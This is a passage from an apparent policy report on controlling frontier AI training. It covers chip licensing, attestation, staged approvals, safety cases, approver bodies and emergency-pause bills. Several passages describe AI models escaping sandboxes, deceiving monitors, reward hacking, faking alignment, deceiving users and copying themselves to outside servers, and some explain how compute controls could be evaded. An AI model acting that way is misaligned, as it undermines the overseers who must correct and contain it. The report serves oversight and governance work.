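6. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops or slows down until it gets another licence.

The chip needs no internet connection, because the owner can supply the licence on a memory stick. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Intel On Demand as a commercial precedent, which lets owners of Intel's server processors activate extra features after buying them.

If the 10²⁵ FLOP run from the earlier example is divided among 10,000 chips, the ceiling gives each chip 10²¹ FLOP. The authority issues this in four instalments of 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, each of which lasts 7.3 days at 40% utilization. The developer loads the first 10,000 licences, one per chip, and starts training. It requests each new instalment about a day before the previous one runs out, and the first three renewals are routine.

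In the fourth week the developer asks for a fifth instalment, which would take the run above the ceiling. The authority refuses because it isn't satisfied that a larger run would be safe. The chips keep running on what is left of the fourth instalment until day 29, when the counters reach zero. In a scheme described by the research organization RAND, the chips would then fall to 1% of their normal performance. The cluster would perform like 100 H100s, and another 10²⁵ FLOP would take about eight years. In Petrie's design, the security circuits would instead make the chips malfunction, and the run would end.

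The developer keeps the model it has trained up to that point and can run it on any other chips that have a licence. It can't use its 10,000 chips to serve customers either, because the counter doesn't distinguish between training and inference. The authority could issue a small extra allowance for serving customers, but it would have to check separately that the developer didn't use it for training.

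A second gap is that the licence limits each chip, while the ceiling applies to the whole training run. If the developer had another 10,000 chips licensed for customer service, it could move them to the training run and reach 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP without any refusal. Closing this gap would require something like the compute receipts that Al Ramiah and colleagues describe.

The larger each instalment is, the longer chips can keep running after the authority decides to stop them. If the authority learns of a danger on day 8, just after the developer has loaded its second weekly instalment, the chips can run for almost another week. Daily licences would shorten this delay to a day at most, but the developer would need 10,000 new ones every day, and a computer failure at the authority could stop every licensed data center in the country.

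### How close licensing is

Al Ramiah and colleagues think companies could introduce offline licensing within a year by updating firmware, the basic software that controls a chip. Such updates can reach chips that are already in use, but a skilled owner might be able to change the firmware, and Al Ramiah and colleagues rate its resistance to tampering as low. Licensing enforced in hardware would be much harder to defeat, but Ansari says it still requires research and development. Ansari cites an estimate from Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

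Al Ramiah and colleagues make licensing part of the "Compute Pause Button", their name for a set of controls. An authority would pause training by declining to renew licences. FLOP caps and connection limits would be further barriers, and chip tracking would help find violations.

The design also includes "model locking", because a developer still has its model after a refusal. The chips would encrypt the model's weights during training, and an oversight body would hold the key. The developer could train and test the model but would need permission to release it or move it to unauthorized chips. This could prevent a premature release and would make stolen weights much less useful. It wouldn't stop the developer from misusing the model on its own authorized chips.

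A thief who stole the licensing key could issue unlimited licences, and a government that held it could shut down other countries' chips by not renewing their licences. Few countries would buy chips on those terms if they had a choice. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring all or most of a group of governments to sign each licence. If all have to sign, any one of them can stop everyone's chips by not signing. A majority rule avoids that, but the majority could then cut off a member it dislikes. Ansari rates shared control of this kind as speculative and found no prototype.

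### Remote attestation

An authority that relies on a chip's meter has to know that the owner hasn't replaced the meter's firmware. Remote attestation lets it check this from a distance. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts up, it calculates a digital fingerprint of its firmware. The authority sends the chip a random number, and the chip uses its key to sign that number and the fingerprint. The authority then checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches an approved version. Because the random number is new each time, the owner can't reuse an old answer.

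This prevents an owner from secretly running altered firmware, as long as the key stays secret and the manufacturer is honest about which keys belong to real chips. It doesn't show whether a computation is dangerous, because genuine chips with approved firmware can still train a forbidden model.

Cloud companies already use attestation to assure customers that their data is safe on rented machines. The H100 has the hardware for attestation, but Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence uses attestation only on the two later generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Attesting a whole training run is also harder than attesting one chip. According to Ansari, the protected mode on Nvidia's chips did not yet cover jobs that run on several chips, although Nvidia had indicated that it would add this.

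### Chips already sold

Most on-chip controls would work only on future chips. Millions of powerful chips without them are already in data centers and will keep working for years. A firmware update could add some functions, but an owner who wants to break the rules has no reason to install it.

Hardware licensing would take five and a half to eight years to spread. If efficiency keeps improving threefold a year, a run that needs 10,000 H100s today would need 24 or fewer by then. An authority could then control new chips very well and still miss a few racks of old ones, which would be enough to train the same model.

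The alternative for old chips is to control the building they are in. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest measuring power use and network traffic from outside the chip, which works with any type of chip, though they are not sure it covers every case. Where it doesn't, inspectors can have the chips switched off and check that they stay off. Barnett and colleagues rate data-center monitoring and restrictions as high in readiness and those built into chips as low, so for the next few years a ceiling would have to rely mainly on people and equipment in known data centers.

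### Physical tampering

Most security features on AI chips were not designed to stop an owner who can take the chip to a laboratory. According to RAND, as Ansari reports, the H100's protections don't defend the chip itself against physical attack, because Nvidia designed them for cloud services where many customers share machines.

The risk depends on the attacker. Ansari argues that existing techniques can in principle deal with ordinary companies, which would mostly look for software flaws. Well-funded criminal groups could attack individual chips, so the protection has to make that more expensive than complying. A government with specialized laboratories could probably defeat any single chip, but to train a large model it would have to repeat the work on thousands of chips, which Ansari considers economically implausible. He is more worried that a government could secretly weaken a chip's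 design or manufacture, because one change would affect every chip in the production run.

He therefore thinks licensing hardware should aim to be tamper-evident, so that an attack leaves traces. International nuclear inspections work on a similar principle, since a country may be able to break the seal on a container of uranium but can't easily hide that it did. A broken seal on a chip is useful only if somebody checks for it, so even a very good licensing system would need inspectors who can enter the data center and open the machines.

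## Approval to exceed a limit: what must be shown and who decides

A licence can stop the developer's chips at 10²⁵ FLOP, but someone must still decide whether the run may continue. The quality of that decision depends on what the developer must show, who judges it, and what happens if the decision is late.

### The parts of an approval

A conditional approval has six parts:

- The request names the run, the weights it starts from, the chips and the extra compute.
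- The evidence is the developer's case that the larger run is acceptably safe.
- The decision-maker is a named person or body with the power to refuse.
- The conditions are what the developer must do while the run continues, such as keeping the model off the internet.
- The expiry date ends the permission, even if the developer hasn't used all the compute.
- The right to revoke lets the decision-maker withdraw the permission early, for instance if the evidence turns out to be false.

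An expiry date matters because training methods improve. If efficiency triples each year, a developer that waits a year before using an approval for 10²⁶ FLOP can train a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the approver reviewed the evidence. Revoking an approval, like ending a chip licence, leaves the developer with the weights it already has.

Only an approval requires the developer to wait for an answer before going ahead. A notification doesn't delay the run. An audit after the fact shows whether the developer kept to the rules, and may lead to a fine or better practice, but by then the model exists and someone could steal it.

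President Trump's executive order of June 2026 asks for access to advanced models a month before their release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Officials could find a serious problem in that month, but the review would be an approval only if they could also refuse the release. The review also comes after training, so it could not control how much compute goes into training a model.

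### A request for ten times the compute

Suppose the developer has reached 10²⁵ FLOP and asks to continue to 10²⁶. The remaining 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 263 days on the same 10,000 H100s. The approver releases the compute in three stages, because if it approved the full amount at once, it might not review the model again for nearly nine months.

| Stage | Total at the end | Time on 10,000 H100s |
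|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 days |
| 2 | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 88 days |
| 3 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 146 days |

Each stage multiplies the total compute by 2 or 2.5. Three equal portions of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be simpler, but the first would quadruple the model's compute before anyone tested it again. With offline licensing, the authority would give each chip another 10²¹ FLOP for the first stage and nothing more until the developer passed the next gate.

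At each gate, testers from outside the training team examine the latest version of the model. They measure its dangerous capabilities, check whether it tries to get around restrictions, and attack the developer's safeguards. They also compare the results with the forecast in the request. If the model is much better at hacking than the developer predicted, that is a reason to stop even if the model is still below the capability threshold, because the case for the next stage relies on the same forecasting method.

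If the tests take two weeks, the chips could stand idle. The developer can avoid this by giving the testers a copy of the weights two weeks before the end of each stage. But in the first stage, that copy would have been trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the model at the gate with about a third more. In the second stage, the difference is only about a tenth. A sensible compromise is to run the full tests on the earlier copy and repeat the most important ones at the gate.

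In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to check the model's behavior and its own safeguards, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports. Gathering evidence from smaller runs is safer than testing a large one halfway through, since the more dangerous model doesn't exist yet, but some behavior may appear only in the large run. OpenAI also set this requirement for itself and judged its own evidence.

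### When results are unclear or late

Test results often fall between a pass and a failure. Suppose one condition for the next stage is that fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks include an attempt by the model to escape from its sandbox, the closed environment it works in. The testers run 3,000 tasks and want 95% confidence in the answer.

- If they see no attempts, the model passes.
- If they see seven or more, it fails.
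- If they see between one and six, the result is unclear.

A single attempt in 3,000 tasks is compatible with a true rate of about 1.6 in 1,000, even though it seems well within the limit. The developer will want to treat this result as a pass, but the approver should withhold approval because the developer has the burden of showing that the run is safe. The developer can ask for more tests, and the model passes if there is still only one attempt after about 4,750 tasks in total. The approver has to fix the maximum number of tasks beforehand; otherwise the developer could keep testing until it got a lucky result.

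This rule will delay some good models. A model that tries to escape in 1 of 10,000 tasks has a 26% chance of trying at least once in 3,000 tasks. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere, which is doubtful if it can recognize a test.

On paper, OpenAI applies a similar rule to alerts from its monitoring system. According to Help Net Security, the responsible teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

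The approval process also needs a rule for when the approver doesn't answer in time. US drug regulation uses two. A company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objects, but it may not sell the drug until the agency approves it. The second rule is better for AI training, because under the first, an understaffed approver would approve the most complicated requests by failing to finish reviewing them.

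A strict rule puts the approver under pressure from the developer, because idle chips are expensive. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, 10,000 of them cost $480,000 a day. The approver could reduce this cost by letting the developer use the chips to serve older models to customers while it waits. It could also start the review period only once the evidence is complete, so that the developer can't use up the time by sending documents late. If the approver misses its deadline, the request could remain unapproved and go to a more senior official, who would have to answer in writing within a week.

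Companies can also shorten the period before a rule takes effect. A draft of Trump's order had a 90-day review period. Trump delayed signing it after industry objected, and the final version allows 30 days, according to PPC Land (2026). A month might be enough to repeat a developer's tests, but it leaves little time to design new ones if the results look odd.

### What a safety case for training contains

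Safety cases come from industries where failures can kill people, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). In a safety case, the developer has to explain why the danger is acceptably small, and the approver checks that argument for flaws. An approver who relies only on tests, by contrast, has to find a danger before refusing.

Training is an unusual subject for such an argument because the finished system doesn't exist yet. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) nevertheless argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy.

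OpenAI published initial guidelines, "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training", on 29 September 2026. They cover only reinforcement learning, not the model's use inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The technical safeguards fall under three headings.

Alignment means getting the model to act as its developers intend. Models in reinforcement learning sometimes find a trick that earns a high score without doing the task properly, and rewarding the trick teaches them to cheat. OpenAI recommends using AI agents and manual checks to clean up the training tasks, and penalizing models that exploit flaws in those tasks. Developers should also track how often a model recognizes that it is being tested and set levels at which this blocks further progress. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning.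 Otherwise training could teach the model to write reasoning that earns a higher score, and the reasoning would no longer help people notice misconduct.

Containment is meant to keep the model from doing harm if alignment fails. Developers should use versions of the model they are training to attack their own sandboxes and every service the model can reach, such as a stored copy of the internet. They should store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, so that an agent can't hide what it did.

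The third heading is monitoring. A live system should catch as many harmful actions as possible, alert someone on call, and automatically pause the affected run before it causes harm. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* page says the guidelines also cover operational practices and incident investigations.

Listing these sensible precautions does not by itself show that it is safe to continue. For the first stage of the example, the developer would have to defend a claim such as "continuing to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP will not let the model cause serious harm during training". It might argue that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful, that the sandbox would stop most attempts, and that the monitors would catch the rest.

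An approver should ask for tests of the whole system rather than accept separate results for each part, because the protections may fail together. Suppose the sandbox fails in 1 of 100 serious attempts, and the monitors miss 1 escape in 20. If the two failures are independent, 1 attempt in 2,000 gets past both. But a model clever enough to break the sandbox may also be good at deceiving the monitors. If half of the escapes also get past the monitors, the figure is 1 in 200. OpenAI concluded from its agents' attack on Hugging Face that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

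A developer requesting ten times the compute would need to provide kinds of evidence that the guidelines do not cover. It should forecast what the model will be able to do at each stage, and state beforehand which results would show that the forecast was wrong. It should also explain how it will protect the weights from theft, and list any internal use of the model it plans during the run, because an unfinished model can help with AI research.

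Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. A failure rate of 1 in 200 may be tolerable if the worst result is a damaged server, but not if it is a pandemic. A safety case can't determine the acceptable level of risk, and a company has an obvious interest in setting it high.

OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thinks fully following the guidelines would be a huge improvement on current practice, though he doesn't know whether it would be enough.

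### The possible approvers

The best-informed approver is usually the least independent. The following table roughly compares the possible approvers. None of those in the last three rows is currently known to have the power to approve training runs above a compute limit.

| Approver | Information | Independence | Speed | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company executives | Nearly complete | None | Hours or days | Control of the company's own runs |
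| Company board | Mostly what managers report | Some | Days or weeks | Can overrule executives |
| Embedded evaluators | Broad, with exclusions | Partial, since the company picks them | Can observe continuously | None |
| Licensed auditors | Whatever their licence entitles them to see | Depends on who picks and pays them | Weeks | Only if a law requires their consent |
| National agency | Whatever it can demand and understand | High, if it resists lobbying | Weeks or months | Could block a run |
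| International body | Whatever states let inspectors see | High towards companies, lower towards states | Probably slowest | Depends on states to enforce its decisions |

### Executives and boards

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework and to define thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them.

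Several frameworks contain a kind of escalation gate. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting both development and deployment in the three policies it compared. The policies were vaguer about outside accountability, stating only an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties. Anthropic has since withdrawn its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate.

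OpenAI's chain of approval is the best documented. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. At the "High" level, the company must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model, and at the "Critical" level it must also have them during development, which can delay training. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation, but management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The framework also allows the board to reverse that decision.

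Since then OpenAI has added a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. According to its November account, the advisory group may review these decisions, and the board's Safety and Security Committee may oversee them. It is unclear from that account which decisions, if any, reach the board.

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Before going ahead, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, plans for dealing with a dangerous capability go to internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council, for approval. In all three companies, the people who give approval work for the company, and only board members or people close to the board might overrule them.

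In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests showed that the model deceived users more often than its predecessor and went beyond what users had authorized. This is evidence that self-approval can work and can lead to a refusal. But the model was already finished and customers might well have disliked it, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel the release. It still hopes to use the same base model for further training.

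The two interests conflict more when a company has to stop a promising run while its rivals continue. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk doesn't increase. A competitor's decision could therefore lower the standard of evidence without making OpenAI's model safer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, in a lawsuit against OpenAI, California's attorney general alleges that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

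The same objection applies to Anthropic's delay of its next large training run from November to January. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic alone decides when this work counts as ready. Anthropic may decide well, but it has published no test that the work must pass, so outsiders can't tell whether it has relaxed its standards.

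### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a company but for another organization. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of them continuing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training process as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

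Six METR employees now have computers, office space and access to internal systems at Anthropic, roughly equal to what its own risk assessment teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR can publish its findings and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticize publicly without revealing the redacted material. This is a clear advance on METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, which relied on documents the company chose to share, written answers and interviews with key employees.

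Evaluators still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Withholding the architecture would make compliance with a compute ceiling harder to verify, because evaluators couldn't use architectural details to check a FLOP figure estimated from chip use.

Anthropic says an evaluator needs expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The expertise includes recognizing when a test has failed, for example because the model is pretending to be aligned. But an evaluator could meet all four conditions and still be unable to stop a run. Anthropic can continue even if METR says publicly that it should not.

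Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners in the largest banks. Those examiners work for an authority with legal power over the bank, while METR is a nonprofit that Anthropic invited in. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory. He expects them to miss things because they would have to read a huge volume of internal documents while designing their own tests. Six people could probably follow one training run closely, so approving large runs might need fewer staff than a general audit, provided the company doesn't start too many at once.

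OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. In November it signed agreements with four outside organizations:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether its models might secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is examining misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce has about six weeks to review OpenAI's tests of alignment after post-training.
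- Goodfire is studying the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports these terms and speaks highly of the four organizations, but concludes that their access is nothing like an employee's. He adds that none of them is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the main purpose of embedded evaluators in Amodei's proposal.

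Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, makes a similar criticism in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says that only two of the organizations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

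These limits matter for approvals because evaluators who have to ask for information must know that it exists. Timing is also a problem. If Apollo's four months began with the developer's run in the example, Apollo would finish at about the same time as the run's first two stages. Embedded evaluators could help at the gates only if they gave interim findings.

### Auditors and the White House Accord

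On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the text, which contains four layers of control:

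1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they don't hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

None of the Accord's four layers is an approval step. A company could find a serious flaw, keep training while it worked on a solution, and still comply. The Accord also sets no compute limit above which a company must ask for permission, but suggests that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

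There is also no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company can choose its auditor and agree on the scope with it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, says the arrangement lets the companies police themselves. That is largely true, though the Accord seems to have had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its four assessors.

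A licensing system for auditors could make the third layer much stronger. The government would decide who is competent to examine training runs, and a developer would need a licensed auditor's signature before passing a gate. Auditors could specialize in AI and pay higher salaries than a public agency, easing the shortage of expertise.

If developers choose and pay their auditors, an auditor that often refuses approval will lose customers. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund would remove most of this incentive to approve. The field is small, though, so an auditor might still hope to work for the developer later. A licensing authority could check a sample of audits and withdraw licences for poor work.

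Auditors also need something definite to check. thezvi supports independent audits of risk reports, but he doubts that anyone could write requirements that are hard for a determined company to game. He claims that Anthropic already has one framework for California's law and another that it actually uses. An auditor might confirm that a report contains every required heading without learning whether its conclusions are right. Staged approval helps because the auditor can compare the forecast from one gate with the results at the next.

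### A national agency

A national agency could refuse permission on behalf of the state, which evaluators and auditors cannot do. It could demand documents, set a common standard for all developers and impose penalties. It could also consider risks that a company has little reason to consider, such as how one large run might affect competitors' plans.

Amodei wants some of this in US law. His November proposals include risk assessments before companies train or internally deploy advanced models, and independent safety tests, with government authority to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). If the government had that authority, his capability thresholds would work as escalation gates.

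OpenAI is more cautious about government approval. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that the company has called for international technical standards for frontier AI, but says they would not automatically create licensing or approval requirements. Its plan for a series of capability limits leaves open how anyone would enforce them and what role governments would play, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The plan therefore does not name who would approve exceeding a limit.

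Existing laws mostly apply later in a model's life than a training license would. OpenAI says its framework for complying with California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act covers models it has deployed externally, and covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. A law that licenses training would have to cover models that have no users yet.

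Critics of licensing worry that the largest companies would control the agency. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei does not consider who would control the officials with power over AI. He also expects that regulating companies that can afford many lawyers would let them write the rules and shut out newcomers. Officials cut the review period in Trump's order by two-thirds after industry objected, which gives some support to the worry that companies would control the agency. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then welcomed the final order.

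The concern about newcomers depends on where the limit is. A small company that trains below 10²⁵ FLOP would need no approval and would not have to pay for a safety case. But if it later wanted to cross the limit, it would face a process designed around the practices of much larger firms. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. If a government agency adopted that body's standards unchanged, the incumbents would have written the rules for newcomers.

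An agency could reduce the danger by publishing its reasons for each decision, with confidential details removed, and by barring officials from joining a developer soon after judging its requests. Smaller companies and independent researchers should also have a say in the standards. These rules would not prevent political pressure. A president who wants faster AI development might appoint people who approve everything, and one with a grudge against a company might appoint people who reject its requests.

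Lack of expertise is probably the harder problem. The people who best understand how to train frontier models mostly work for the companies that train them, and those companies can pay them more than any agency can. The agency could partly solve this by following the banking model and placing its own examiners inside the companies, or giving evaluators like METR a legal right to report to it. It would then have both an evaluator's information and a state's power to refuse. It would still need some experts of its own, because an official who can't judge a safety case will either follow the evaluator's advice every time or believe whichever side argues better.

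### An international body

An international body could apply the same limit to developers in rival countries. This matters most if each government suspects that the others will approve anything their own companies request. MIRI's draft treaty requires both American and Chinese inspectors to approve mid-sized runs, so each side can block the other's runs.

Giving both countries a veto makes a dangerous approval less likely, but it also lets each country delay its rival for reasons unrelated to safety. An inspector could keep asking for more evidence while a competitor in the inspector's own country caught up. The treaty would need an appeal procedure, though a neutral panel would have to see the same commercial and military secrets. Both governments may find it easier to allow only small runs than to agree on how to judge large ones.

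Decisions would also be slower. Approving the developer's first stage might take longer than the 29 days of training, especially if translators and government lawyers had to work on every safety case. The body could publish standard requirements for routine runs and decide individually on unusual ones. Standard requirements would work better for small runs, where there is more experience to draw on, than for a run of unprecedented size.

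An international body's refusal could stop a developer only if the developer's own government enforced it, or if the body controlled something the developer needed, such as the key for its chip licences. States have been reluctant to hand over such control. They would give up less under OpenAI's proposal for cooperation between national AI safety institutes, including those of India, Japan and the United Kingdom. The institutes would agree on common tests, reporting thresholds and severity levels for incidents, but each country would decide whether a developer needs permission.

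## What triggers an emergency pause and who can order it

Whoever orders an emergency pause may have only hours or days to decide, and less evidence than an approver would want. The law or agreement that authorizes the pause therefore has to specify in advance what counts as an emergency and who may declare one.

### What can set off a pause

Suppose the developer with 10,000 H100s is halfway through its run to 10²⁶ FLOP and already uses the unfinished model for internal research. Five kinds of event could lead someone to order a pause.

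| Trigger | Example | What someone has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Harm done | The agents disable a hospital network and patients die | The damage, and that the model caused it |
| Incident without large harm | An agent copies itself to an outside server, and staff delete the copy | What the agent did |
| Failed test | In a sealed test, the model finds a way to shut down a power grid | That the test result is sound |
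| Security breach | Hackers copy the weights | That someone got in, and what they took |
| Forecast of imminent harm | Officials learn that a terrorist group is about to use the model to make a weapon | How likely the harm is |

Harm is the easiest trigger to prove, because investigators can count deaths and add up losses. But a pause ordered after harm has occurred can only prevent a repeat, which does little good if the first disaster is very large.

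An incident can serve as a warning without causing major harm. But it is hard to decide which incidents are serious enough to trigger a pause, because models fairly often overstep their instructions in small ways. If every such case counted as an emergency, developers would hardly ever be able to restart.

A failed test can lead to a pause before anyone outside the company is at risk, though tests can miss real dangers or flag safe models. A security breach can also lead to a pause, even though the model may be working as intended. The pause doesn't recover stolen weights, but it can keep the developer from finishing a stronger model that the same thieves could take.

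A forecast can trigger a pause before a problem occurs, but it is also the easiest trigger to get wrong and the easiest for a developer to dispute.

Someone also has to notice an incident before it can trigger a pause. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that, in ten trials of 40 simulated attacks, Anthropic's automated monitors caught only 8 attacks every time and missed half of the attacks in all ten trials. The figures come from a report on Claude Opus 4.6, so newer monitors may do better. But noticing an incident depends on monitors like these, which belong to the company that would have to stop work.

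### Coordinated pausing

Proposals to tie a pause to a test result date back to at least 2023. Earlier calls for a temporary moratorium on frontier AI did not depend on what any particular model could do. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that a developer should stop work whenever one of its models fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers should stop similar work too.

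During the pause, the developer would halt current and planned training of the model and similar models, including fine-tuning, and would not deploy them. It would also restrict access to similar models that customers already use, which is possible only if nobody has published their weights. It would stop publishing related research so that others couldn't quickly build the same thing. Work could resume once the developer understood the capability and had adequate safeguards.

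Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme:

- Pausing is entirely voluntary, and developers do it because of public pressure.
- The participating developers agree with each other to pause under certain conditions.
- One auditor tests the models of several developers, who all agree to pause if any model fails.
- The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

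Public pressure works only if the public hears about the failed test, and the developer may prefer to keep it quiet. An agreement among developers is firmer, but competitors who jointly decide to hold back products may violate antitrust law. A shared auditor could ease this problem, because each developer would contract with the auditor, who would notify the others. Only a legal duty binds a developer who doesn't want to take part.

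Alaga and Schuett don't specify the threshold for a pause, which is the most important number in their scheme. They want it to be high because a pause is so intrusive, but they also want to avoid missing a dangerous model, and they don't say how to balance the two. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought developers should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but the experts may have had very different ideas of what "sufficiently" means. The scheme also leaves unclear which models count as similar, so a rival could argue that its own model is different enough to continue.

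Several companies have since promised to stop if their own models cross a threshold, but none of the leading developers is known to have promised to stop if a rival's model fails a test, as coordinated pausing requires.

### Two bills in the US Congress

On 23 July 2026, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills that would let the government order a stop. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, covers frontier AI generally and addresses emergency orders in section 8. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, deals only with shutdowns.

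| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce, after consulting the Under Secretary for AI Security | Secretary of Homeland Security, through the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Finding | An imminent catastrophic risk | A "covered incident" has occurred |
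| What the order can stop | Development, deployment and internal use, in whole or in part | Running the model, user access or the whole system; the list does not mention training |
| Duration | Up to 45 days, then 90-day orders that the Secretary can renew | No time limit |
| Appeal | Hearing at the Commerce Department, and a court after the final order | Petition to the Department within 48 hours, and an appeals court within 60 days |
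| Penalties | Up to $10 million per violation per day, and up to 10 years in prison for willful violations | Up to $20 million a day |
| Checking compliance | No inspection procedure | Audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review |

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon in a way that isn't publicly available; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. A risk is "imminent" if it is present or impending, so the Secretary can act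 on a forecast.

The AI Kill Switch Act needs an event. A covered incident is any of the following, if it happens outside of structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- a system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
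- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

Only the second item requires the conduct to cause harm. The Department could therefore act on quite small incidents, though its order has to be proportionate. But it could not act on a forecast of harm, however serious. If intelligence officials learned that someone was about to use a model to release a pathogen, only the FRONTIER Act would let the government stop the model beforehand.

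Under either bill, the theft of weights by human hackers would not alone justify an order. The FRONTIER Act counts such theft as a "critical safety incident", but an order would still require an imminent catastrophic risk.

The bills also differ in how they treat training. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary halt a training run. The order would also apply to modified versions of the model and to any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs, so the developer couldn't avoid the order by distilling the model. An order under the Kill Switch Act could stop inference. That would interrupt reinforcement learning, which requires running the model, but not pretraining.

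### Which models and companies the bills cover

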